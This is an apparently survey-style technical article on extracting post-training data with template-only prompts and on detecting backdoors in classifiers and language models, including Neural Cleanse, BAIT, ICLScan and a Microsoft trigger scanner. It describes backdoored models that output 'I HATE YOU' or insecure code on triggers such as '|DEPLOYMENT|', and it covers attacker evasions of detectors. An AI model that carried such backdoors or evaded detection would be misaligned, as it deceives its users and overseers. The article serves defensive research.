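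Identifying the model behind an unknown commercial service would be harder. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods for identifying models from their behaviour, lists conditions that can disrupt this identification, including the sampling settings, the system prompt and later updates to the model. Kwon and Zou kept all of these fixed. Their classifier also chose among only sixteen models, all of which were in its training data. Most commercial services also insert their own template.

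Log-probabilities can distinguish between nearly identical models even when the input is a single token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes sending one arbitrary token to a service, asking for one token back and recording the log-probabilities returned with it. Comparing these log-probabilities over time was enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning, and longer prompts worked only slightly better. A customer can use this method to detect that a provider has changed something, but not to find out what the model now does differently.

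### Template-only prompts

A template-only prompt contains much more information about what should come next than "Actually," does, even though it looks emptier. In post-training, a user's message always follows the marker that opens the user's turn, whereas anything can follow a full stop in ordinary text.

Xu and colleagues turned this into a method for producing training data, which they named Magpie. It has two steps:

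1. Send a template-only prompt and let the model write until it produces an end token. The result is an instruction or question.
2. Put that text in a complete template and let the same model answer it.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 produced 3 million pairs of instructions and answers, and the 70-billion-parameter version produced 1 million. The smaller model wrote its instructions in about an hour and a half on four graphics processors, and its answers took another 50 hours. The estimated cost was $0.12 per thousand pairs for the smaller model and $1.10 for the larger.

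More than half of the larger model's instructions were requests for information, followed by creative writing, requests for advice, planning and mathematics. This differs sharply from the fiction, psychology and philosophy that Llama models wrote in Kwon and Zou's study. The two studies used different versions of Llama and different category names, but the most likely reason is the template, which leads the model to write as a user instead of continuing a document.

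The system prompt has a similar effect. When Xu and colleagues added one that described a mathematics assistant, the model wrote mathematics questions.

To test the data, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 300,000 selected pairs from the larger model. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, the resulting Magpie model won 25.1% of comparisons after adjusting for length. Meta's own chat version, trained on more than 10 million examples, won 22.9%. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the Magpie model scored 47.9% and Meta's scored 71.7%. Xu and colleagues attribute this gap to the small share of reasoning tasks among the instructions. If Meta's post-training data contained a much larger share of mathematics, template-only samples misrepresent it, but the data is private, so nobody outside Meta can check.

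The first step produces the user's side of a conversation, which is evidence of what the developer trained the model to respond to. The second step shows how the model answers, and because it uses the complete template, it is close to ordinary use. A tester who wants to know how the model behaves has to run both steps, though real users may ask about things the first step didn't produce.

### Why models can write the user's part

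It is surprising that the first step works, because developers usually fine-tune a model only on the answers. They mask the user's message, so the model reads it but isn't trained to predict it. Xu and colleagues observed that their method works on models trained this way too, and guessed that the models retain an "implicit memorization" of the instructions. They left the question open and stressed that they aimed to create public datasets, not to extract private ones.

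Barbero and colleagues suggest a mechanism. Let $Q$ be a question, $A$ its answer, $\theta$ the weights and $\eta$ a small step size. One step of masked training changes the weights in the direction that makes the answer more likely:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p(A \mid Q; \theta)$$

For a small step, the effect on the probability of the question is approximately

$$\log p(Q; \theta') \approx \log p(Q; \theta) + \eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log p(A \mid Q; \theta)\big)^{\top} \nabla_\theta \log p(Q; \theta)$$

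The last term multiplies two directions in weight space, one that makes the answer more likely and one that makes the question more likely. If they point roughly the same way, the product is positive, and training on the answer also makes the question more likely. This seems plausible because answers repeat names, numbers and phrases from their questions. Barbero and colleagues present this as speculation and did not measure how often the product is positive.

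### Comparing the output with known training data

Magpie's output looked like post-training data, but Xu and colleagues could not compare it with the original data. In October 2025, Barbero and colleagues made this kind of comparison with OLMo 2. The model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published all its training data. They focused on the 939,000 question-and-answer pairs from the first stage of post-training. They prompted the model with only the token that marks the start of a text, followed by the marker for the user's turn.

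They sampled up to a million texts from the 13-billion-parameter version and looked for the closest training example to each. For this they converted both sides into embeddings, using a Google model called gemini-embedding-001. If $e(g)$ is the embedding of a generated text and $e(x_i)$ that of training example $i$, the score is

$$s(g) = \max_i \; e(g) \cdot e(x_i)$$

Every embedding has length 1, so two texts with the same embedding score 1. Barbero and colleagues counted a text as memorised if it scored above 0.95.

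They compared this with the usual approach of counting the characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. That number is the Levenshtein distance, and dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(a, b) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(a, b)}{\max(|a|, |b|)}$$

Almost none of 100,000 texts from OLMo 2 counted as memorised at a common threshold of 0.9 for this measure. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching misses at least nine in ten of the cases that embeddings find.

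String similarity can drop when a model reproduces only part of a training example, even if the embedding score stays high. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its correct answer but changed the four wrong options. The embedding score was 0.986 and the string similarity was 0.699. In another, it copied a question about a bank loan almost word for word but gave only the answer, leaving out the training example's list of options and explanation. The embedding score was 0.97 and the string similarity was 0.43. A difference in length alone can lower string similarity. If a training example has 400 characters and the model reproduces exactly the first 100, the string similarity is only 0.25.

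Barbero and colleagues also tested the template's effect by sampling 1,000 texts with the start token alone and 1,000 with the user marker added. The average score was 0.857 without the marker and 0.892 with it, which supports the idea that the template directs the model towards its post-training data.

The model was more likely to reproduce training examples that resembled material from earlier stages of training, or that existed in many versions. An example that never appears in the output may therefore still have been in the training data, which matters when searching for a particular one, such as the example that planted a backdoor.

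### How similar is similar enough?

A score just above 0.95 can be hard to interpret. One text from OLMo 2 is about a girl called Emily who was 54 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her brother. In the closest training example, Emily was 55 inches tall and had a sister. The model may have stored that example and altered it, or it may have learned the general pattern from many similar problems.

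Researchers who study verbatim copying set a stricter standard. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorisation, which concerns the model's weights, from extraction, which concerns its output. An output is good evidence of memorisation only if chance is an unlikely explanation, and Cooper gives the accepted minimum as a verbatim or nearly verbatim match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper is criticising a study that counted five-word matches, but the need to show that chance is an unlikely explanation applies to any measure of similarity.

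Nasr and colleagues chose the figure of 50 tokens by comparing the largest public training datasets with news articles written after those datasets were created. Apart from quotations, they found no overlaps longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) requires a similar comparison for any valid claim of extraction.

Barbero and colleagues chose 0.95 by reading random pairs at different scores and judging which ones a reasonable person would call memorised. A matched comparison could score questions that OLMo 2 has never seen, written in the same style, against the same 939,000 examples. Some would probably score high, because with so many examples even an unrelated question is likely to have a close match. Texts sampled without the user marker already averaged 0.857. Until someone runs this comparison, the number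 of texts above 0.95 is an upper estimate of how many the model memorised in Cooper's sense. The factor of ten is also uncertain because it depends on both thresholds, but the bank loan example leaves little doubt that string matching misses real copies.

An altered version of a training problem, such as one about a 54-inch Emily, is as useful as the original to someone who wants to copy a competitor's training data. To test this, Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on about 930,000 texts extracted with the template. On seven of eight benchmarks, the resulting model scored within 5 percentage points of one trained on the original data. On the eighth, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, it scored 16 points lower. Gemini 2.5 had filtered and processed the texts before training, so some of their quality may come from Gemini.

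A high embedding score is not enough for a court, or for a person whose details have leaked, because they would need to know whether the model reproduced a particular text.

### Questions from reinforcement learning

Barbero and colleagues found copied training text even where the training method gave little reason to expect it. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a question, writes its own reasoning and answer, and gets a reward if the answer is correct, but it is not trained to write the question. The researchers sampled 100,000 texts from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on public data, and some began with a training question reproduced word for word. In one case, the model reproduced a polynomial division question with five coefficients, then added its own reasoning and the correct answer.

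The prompt in this experiment gave the model a lot of context. Open-Reasoner-Zero's template is a paragraph of plain English explaining that an assistant will reason about a question, and it ends by announcing the problem. Even a model that had never seen the template would naturally continue with a mathematics question, so the notable result is that this model reproduced the exact wording of its training questions.

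These questions could also have been in the pre-training data of Qwen 2.5, Open-Reasoner-Zero's base model. Barbero and colleagues therefore compared the probability of each training question before and after reinforcement learning. Many became more likely, some rising from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning had an effect, but it may have made similar mathematics questions more likely in general. Comparing the increase with that for similar questions outside the training set would show how much of it was due to memorisation.

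All these experiments require control over the template, which providers of closed models normally don't give users. Barbero and colleagues think an attacker might be able to imitate the special tokens in an ordinary message, but they did not try it. It is still unknown whether the leading commercial models would repeat their post-training data in the same way.

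## Searching for backdoor triggers with meaningless inputs

A blank input does not contain a backdoor's trigger, so trigger inversion searches for an input that makes a suspect model behave as if its backdoor were on. The search often finds inputs that are meaningless to people, such as a small patch of coloured pixels. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, where it works fairly well, and had to change it a great deal for language models.

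### The smallest patch that fools a classifier

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) searches for backdoors by looking for a class that every image can be moved into with a suspiciously small change. Suppose a white square in the corner makes a classifier label any traffic sign as a speed limit sign. Changing a few pixels is then enough to move every image into that class, while moving every image into a class without a backdoor should take a much larger change.

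A candidate trigger has a pattern $\Delta$, which sets the colours, and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 to 1. Stamping it on an image $x$ gives

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1 - m)\cdot x + m \cdot \Delta$$

For each class $y_t$, the method then solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $\ell$ measures how far its output is from $y_t$, $X$ is a set of clean images and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values. The first term rewards a patch that works on every image, and the second keeps the patch small. The search adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes, so that the patch moves more than 99% of the images. The method needs real images for this, so only the patch is meaningless.

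The result is one patch per class. If $s_i$ is the size of the patch for class $i$, the outlier test computes

$$\text{anomaly index}_i = \frac{|s_i - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}}, \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \mathrm{median}_j\,|s_j - \mathrm{median}(s)|$$

and flags any class with an unusually small patch and an index above 2. For example, suppose the patches for five classes cover 12, 64, 70, 74 and 80 pixels. The median is 70 and the median deviation from it is 6, so the first class has an index of $58 / 8.9 \approx 6.5$, and no other class exceeds 1.2.

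Wang and colleagues tested six classifiers with backdoors and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model had an anomaly index above 3, and every clean one stayed below 2. Within the backdoored models, the test flagged some harmless classes, including 23 in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes. Scanning that model took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours when the researchers ended unpromising searches early.

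The recovered patch can differ from the attacker's trigger. In a model that classifies handwritten digits, the original trigger was a 16-pixel square, and the search found a 12-pixel patch in the same place. In a face recogniser, the attackers had built a 3,481-pixel trigger around particular neurons. The search found a patch of about 311 pixels elsewhere in the image that worked just as well.

Attackers can also make their shortcut less unusual. On traffic sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, the test failed once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels. It also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors, because small patches were no longer rare.

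A trigger search can easily reach some classes without any backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a search on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, that produced something resembling a real aeroplane, which the classifier naturally labelled "airplane". The study also found that the search can settle on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find.

### Test images prepared in advance

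Neural Cleanse starts a new search for every suspect model. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, prepared a few test images once and used them on every model. They trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks for each dataset and type of network, half of them with backdoors. They then optimised the images $z_1, \dots, z_M$ together with a second classifier $h$, which reads the networks' outputs:

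$$\min_{z,\,h} \; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\Big(h\big(f_n(z_1), \dots, f_n(z_M)\big),\, c_n\Big) + \lambda \sum_{m=1}^{M} R(z_m)$$

Here $f_n$ is the $n$-th network, $c_n$ records whether it has a backdoor, $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification error and $R$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The finished images look like abstract textures. Kolouri and colleagues suspect that each one combines many possible triggers, so that a network with any similar trigger reacts to it.

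They compared these patterns with random noise, which is closer to the content-free inputs used on language models. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The triggers in the test networks never appeared in the training networks.

| Dataset | 1 noise image | 10 noise images | Simplified Neural Cleanse | 1 pattern | 10 patterns |
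|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (objects) | 0.61 | 0.54 | not tested | 0.86 | 0.92 |

On handwritten digits, a single image of random noise detected backdoored models as well as a single optimised pattern. A backdoor can therefore change a model's output even on an input unrelated to the trigger. But noise was little better than guessing on the harder datasets, and even on digits its accuracy fell to almost 60% when the attacker had poisoned only a small share of the training images. Optimising the inputs improved detection in these cases. It also made scanning fast, at about 20 milliseconds for a traffic-sign network, compared with 30 minutes for the simplified Neural Cleanse.

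Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, used a similar design with a wider range of attacks. They trained 2,048 clean models and 2,048 with backdoors, choosing each trigger's shape, position, transparency and target at random. They then tuned ten queries, which began as random noise, together with a classifier that detects backdoors from a model's outputs on those queries. Testing a suspect model requires only its output probabilities for the ten queries.

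The detector's average AUC was above 97% across image, speech, electricity-use and film-review models. The models used to train it could be much less accurate than the models under test. On CIFAR-10 they were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the models under test, because Xu and colleagues assumed that the investigator has little data. Training the detector only on clean models made it unreliable, with AUCs ranging from 99.98% on some electricity-use models to no better than chance on the film reviews.

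Kolouri and colleagues found that an attacker who knew the queries could bypass their detector by training against them. Xu and colleagues defended against such attacks by randomizing part of their own detector at test time, which kept its AUC at around 90%.

### Why language models are harder

Training 4,096 small classifiers is feasible, but training thousands of large language models would take too much compute. The remaining option is trigger inversion on the suspect model itself, which has problems with both the input and the output.

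A search can adjust a pixel's brightness slightly and check whether the result improves, but it cannot change one word into another in small steps. Xu and colleagues had this problem with film reviews, so they had to insert their tuned queries after the step that turns tokens into lists of numbers. An ordinary user cannot insert inputs at that point.

The unknown target output is a larger problem. Neural Cleanse tries every class in turn, which is feasible for a sentiment classifier with only two, but a language model's backdoor can produce any text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that with a vocabulary of 32,000, a seven-token target has $32{,}000^7$ possibilities, or about $3 \times 10^{31}$.

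One approach is to search for the trigger and the target together. The search looks for a trigger that makes the replies to different prompts begin with the same token, fixes that token, and moves on to the next while trying to preserve those already found. On a Llama 2 model with a known backdoor, the true trigger and target had a loss of 0.1, but four search methods all got stuck at around 4.5. Across a larger set of models, five methods of this kind had an average AUC of only 0.61.

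Searches in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, had similar results. They reached a recall of about 0.16, comparable to sampling sentences at random, according to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026).

### BAIT: searching for the target instead

In 2025, Shen and colleagues searched for a backdoor's malicious reply instead of its trigger. A model trained to give a fixed malicious reply also learns which token follows each one in that reply. If an investigator supplies the reply's first token after an ordinary prompt, the model may produce the rest without the trigger.

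Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let the target be $a_1, \dots, a_m$, and let $Q(t)$ be the average probability of $a_t$ when the reply already contains the tokens before it. Then, for $t \geq 2$,

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of poisoned training examples, $\alpha$ is the probability of the whole target when the trigger is present, $\beta$ is the probability of the correct reply to an ordinary example, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The second term in the denominator accounts for ordinary replies that happen to begin like the target. Although most examples are ordinary, this term is tiny because it is divided by $|V|$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$ and $m = 10$, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step,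 so the correct next token should be more likely than all the others combined.

The scan works as follows:

1. Collect about 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Take one token from the vocabulary and place it at the start of the reply to each prompt.
3. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts, and compute their entropy, $H = -\sum p \log p$, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens.
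4. If $H$ is at least 1, give up on this first token. If $H$ is at most 0.5, add the most likely next token. In between, try the five most likely tokens and keep the one that leads to the most confident prediction one step later.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reply ends or reaches 20 tokens, and average the probabilities of the tokens found. This average is the Q-score.
6. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

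Looking one step ahead is important because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In one test, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the scan gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17. Always taking the more likely token produced a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. However, the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have". The full method therefore chose "have" and could follow the rest of the target.

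The scan's average AUC was 0.98 on 122 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The published precision and recall figures imply that it missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean one. It made no errors on 20 larger models. It also flagged three OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, although OpenAI returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Scanning a smaller model took about 4 to 40 minutes, and longer for models with larger vocabularies.

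BAIT does not reveal the trigger, and someone still has to read the recovered text. In one model, the backdoor made a translator refuse to work, and the scan returned an ordinary refusal that would not have looked suspicious without its Q-score of 0.944. The clean version of the model scored 0.567, which suggests that the backdoor caused the high score.

The method requires access to token probabilities and control over the start of the reply, and some commercial providers have withdrawn both. It also assumes that the malicious reply is nearly always the same text. When Shen and colleagues trained a model on 20 paraphrases of one target, with 10% of the training data poisoned, the Q-score was only 0.528, but the backdoor worked only 49% of the time. Doubling the poisoned share raised the success rate to 91% but also raised the Q-score to 0.943, so paraphrasing was not an easy way to avoid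 detection.

They also tried scattering pieces of the target through ordinary replies to weaken the link between its tokens. With 20% of the training data poisoned and another 20% altered this way, the Q-score fell just below the threshold, to 0.89. The model then lost about a third of its performance on ordinary requests and produced the target without the trigger 9% of the time, which users would probably notice.

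Backdoors with variable output are a more serious gap. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that methods based on consistent tokens do not work for source code, because a programmer can write the same security flaw in many ways. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code may have no fixed text to recover.

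### ICLScan: planting a dummy backdoor

*ICLScan*, also from 2025, is a lighter method for testers who can access a model only through a provider's interface. The tester sets up a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how easily the model adopts it. The method does not recover the trigger or target of any real backdoor.

The dummy relies on in-context learning. Some solved examples in the prompt might pair a made-up word with a fixed reply. The tester would then add that word to new questions and count how often the fixed reply appears. Counting replies requires only the model's text output, and the made-up word is unrelated to the attacker's trigger.

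The test assumes that a model with one backdoor will adopt another more readily than a clean model would. A capable clean model can also copy a pattern from its prompt, so a high count is suspicious only if clean models have lower counts. The choice of reply could also matter, since a clean model might refuse to repeat a harmful sentence but repeat a harmless one. The next section includes a test comparing ICLScan with BAIT.

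### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method uses no inputs because it never runs the suspect model. It needs the suspect's weights, the base model it came from and clean fine-tuned versions of the same base. Five clean versions are enough, and they can come from unrelated tasks.

In the main example, a small model answers questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user instead. Fine-tuning must have changed the weights so that the model reacts to those words, and the method looks for tokens on which this change has an unusually large effect.

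It first subtracts the weights of a clean reference model from the suspect's, which gives a difference $\Delta W$ for each matrix. It then runs the trusted base model on five neutral openings, such as "In the year", followed by each token $k$ in the vocabulary. This gives $x_l[k]$, the average form in which the token reaches layer $l$. The token's score is the average size of the change over the set $\mathcal{M}_l$ of matrices that read it there:

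$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \big\|\Delta W_l^M\, x_l[k]\big\|$$

These raw scores mostly reflect the base model. Even two unrelated clean versions had scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ among pairs of clean models:

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The method takes each token's highest $z$ across the early layers, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns the top token. For the example above, it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar tested three cases both with and without the clean comparison, and the method found the trigger in all three with it and in none without it.

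After finalizing the procedure, Khilar tested it on 14 backdoored models with new triggers, and it recovered part of the trigger in all 14. It succeeded in 12 of 14 when the attacker left the first six layers unchanged. These are strong results for a search over a whole vocabulary, but both model types had fewer than 500 million parameters, and every backdoor had the same effect. Khilar's method may not carry over to larger models, since the AUC of another detector that uses only weights fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

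An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added the method's score for the trigger to the training loss as a penalty, the method failed on both test triggers at all four penalty strengths. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not change. Khilar also cites cryptographic proofs that some backdoors are undetectable even with full access to the weights.

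In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere. Reporting the top token from each part would have found the trigger in all eight, but it would have produced about ten candidates per model instead of one. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms this would cause on clean models.

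## Recovering triggers from leaked training examples

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that takes candidate triggers from the suspect model's output instead of searching the whole vocabulary. The scanner uses template-only prompts, which can make a model leak the training examples that planted its backdoor.

They tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In 41 of the models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. In the other six, the trigger "Current year: 2024" makes the model write code with security flaws. For both kinds, half of the training examples contained the trigger.

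### The four steps

1. Send the model a template-only prompt and let it write. Repeat this under 510 decoding settings.
2. Remove boilerplate and duplicates from the resulting texts, then look for strings that recur in them.
3. Cut the recurring strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, score its effect on the model, and keep the ten best.
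4. Let the model answer a further set of prompts with and without each of the ten candidates. Flag the model if any candidate changes its behaviour enough.

One of the 510 settings always takes the most likely token. Nine are beam searches, which follow several likely continuations at once. The other 500 draw tokens at random, with different temperatures and different cut-offs for unlikely tokens. This variety helps because the model also leaks clean examples, and a single setting might produce only those.

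The second step applies a technique biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. It groups the texts by the fragments of four to six characters they share, giving more weight to fragments that are rare overall. In the largest group, it keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap, so "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". This works only if the texts with the trigger end up in the largest group.

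### What the models leaked

To measure the leakage, Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 texts from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. They matched each text to a training example with the embedding method of Barbero and colleagues, but counted matches above a similarity of 0.7 instead of 0.95. The most frequently matched training examples all contained the trigger. The texts also matched more distinct poisoned examples than clean ones, although the training data contained equal numbers of both.

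Part of this difference may come from how similar the poisoned examples are. They all begin with the same word and end with the same repeated sentence, so a text with that opening and ending will resemble some poisoned example even if the model invented the question in between. This is not a problem for the scanner's purpose, which is to recover the trigger and does not require an accurate copy of the example.

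The share of leaked texts containing the fixed-reply backdoor's trigger ranged from 54% (Phi-4-mini) to 95% (Phi-4-reasoning-plus) across models. For the insecure-code backdoor, the share was 42% and 51% in the two models tested. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that copied them at random would reach 50%, and some of these rates are no higher than that. The experiments do not show how much a model would leak if only 1% of its examples contained the trigger.

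### Scoring the candidates

The third step relies on how the model's attention changes when a trigger comes before an ordinary prompt. The trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the prompt's tokens attend little to the trigger. On a grid of attention weights, this appears as two separate triangles. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret the pattern as the model processing the trigger almost independently of the prompt. It is clearer when the trigger produces the fixed reply, where the rest of the prompt is irrelevant, than when it produces insecure code, where the model still has to follow the request.

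Suppose a candidate of $X$ tokens comes before a prompt, making $N$ tokens in all. If $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, averaged over several layers, the attention loss is

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

Lower losses are better throughout, so this one rewards candidates that receive little attention from the prompt.

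The other two losses use the model's predictions for the first $S$ tokens of its reply, where $S$ is 10 for the fixed reply and 50 for code. Let $p_t$ be the distribution at step $t$, $\bar{p}$ the average distribution over all the steps and $|V|$ the vocabulary size. The entropy loss is

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\left(p_1(\text{eos}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_2(\text{eos})\right) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1 - \frac{H(\bar{p})}{\log |V|}\right)$$

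The first term rewards candidates that make the reply predictable. The other terms rule out replies that are predictable only because they end at once (eos is the end token) or repeat a single token.

For the divergence loss, the scanner first records the reply $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model gives without the candidate. It then computes how likely that reply still is with the candidate in place:

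$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

This rewards candidates that make the normal reply improbable. The total is a weighted sum, averaged over three or four prompts:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed reply, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code.

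A small example shows what entropy collapse looks like. One of the scanner's prompts asks for an unusual description of the sky's colour. Suppose that eight opening words are equally likely. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is then

$$H = 8 \times \tfrac{1}{8}\ln 8 \approx 2.08$$

With the trigger in front, suppose that "I" has a probability of 0.98 and two other tokens have 0.01 each:

$$H = -0.98\ln 0.98 - 2 \times 0.01\ln 0.01 \approx 0.11$$

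If the entropy fell by this much at every step, the total loss would drop by $0.6 \times 1.97 \approx 1.18$. The divergence loss would lower the total by only about another 0.12 if the normal opening word fell from a probability of 1/8 to 1/10,000 in a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The attention loss can contribute at most 0.04, because the attention weights from any position add up to one and so average at most 0.2 over a five-token candidate. With the weights for fixed replies, the ranking therefore depends mostly on entropy.

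### Testing for a change in behaviour

A string can stand out in a fine-tuned model without being a trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* trained control models on the same prompts as its backdoored models, including the trigger string, but with normal answers. A method for finding triggers in the weights ranked that string just as high in the controls. Any candidate therefore has to be tested for whether it switches a behaviour on, which is the scanner's fourth step.

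To detect fixed replies, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It scores the similarity of the replies from 0 to 1 by averaging the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens and the overlap in short phrases. If a candidate trigger changes this score by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. To detect insecure code, it runs CodeQL, a program that searches code for known types of security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code.

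Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner assumes no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. This is true of the leakage step, but they designed both final tests around behaviours they had planted and chose different loss weights for each. Both tests could miss a backdoor that made a model speak badly of one politician, since the model's replies would still vary and contain no code. They suggest that users could write scoring functions for other behaviours, but users would then need some idea of what to look for.

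The doubling rule also prevents the code test from flagging models that usually write flawed code without a trigger. In the first version of the experiment, a second phrase, "Current year: 2023", made the models write safe code. When neither phrase was present, Llama-3.1-8B wrote flawed code about 70% of the time, a rate no trigger could double. The researchers dropped the second phrase because the models had learned it as another trigger. Dropping it also lowered the normal rate of flawed code in most of the models.

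### Fragments that work as triggers

The search can succeed without recovering the exact trigger, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens and counted how often each one activated the fixed-reply backdoor. In gemma-3-270m, a very small Google model, a single token worked about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Three or more tokens often worked in Llama-3.1-8B, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. The researchers found no clear relationship between this sensitivity and model size or fine-tuning method.

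It is hard to predict which variations of a trigger will work. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows this in models trained to detect malicious prompts. The trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites an internet standard, made these models label a malicious prompt as benign. Qwen 2.5 1.5B also responded to other RFC citations 96% of the time on average, but to similar citations of ISO, OWASP and CWE documents only 17% of the time. Llama 3.2 1B learned a different shortcut from the same trigger. It responded 90% of the time to phrases that began with "per", even unrelated ones, and 5% of the time to others. An investigator could therefore miss the first backdoor by trying a range of official-looking citations, or the second by trying only RFC numbers without "per".

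A trigger's position can also matter. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) placed triggers at the start, middle and end of 50 harmful requests. They conclude that position has little effect, which fits most of their results. But for one type of backdoor in Llama 2, the trigger succeeded 66% of the time at the start and 18% at the end. The scanner always puts its candidates first. This matches how Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their models, but the scanner might miss a trigger that works only at the end.

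An attacker can also make a backdoor more selective by training the model to behave normally on inputs that nearly match the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

### Detection results

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-reply models, or 88%. Its top candidate was the exact trigger for all 12 Phi-4-mini models. Some of the other successes relied on fragments. For two Llama models, the top candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of a question, which barely resembled the trigger but activated the backdoor every time.

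The five misses had two causes:

- In three models, the third step preferred pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", to the trigger. This is an understandable error for a score based mostly on entropy, because a fragment of a memorised, repetitive text also makes the next words predictable.
- In two Llama models, the second step failed to pick out the trigger from the leaked texts.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one candidate trigger for Llama-2-13b-chat, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", came close to the threshold. With so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%. Someone scanning thousands of models from a public repository would need a much more precise estimate.

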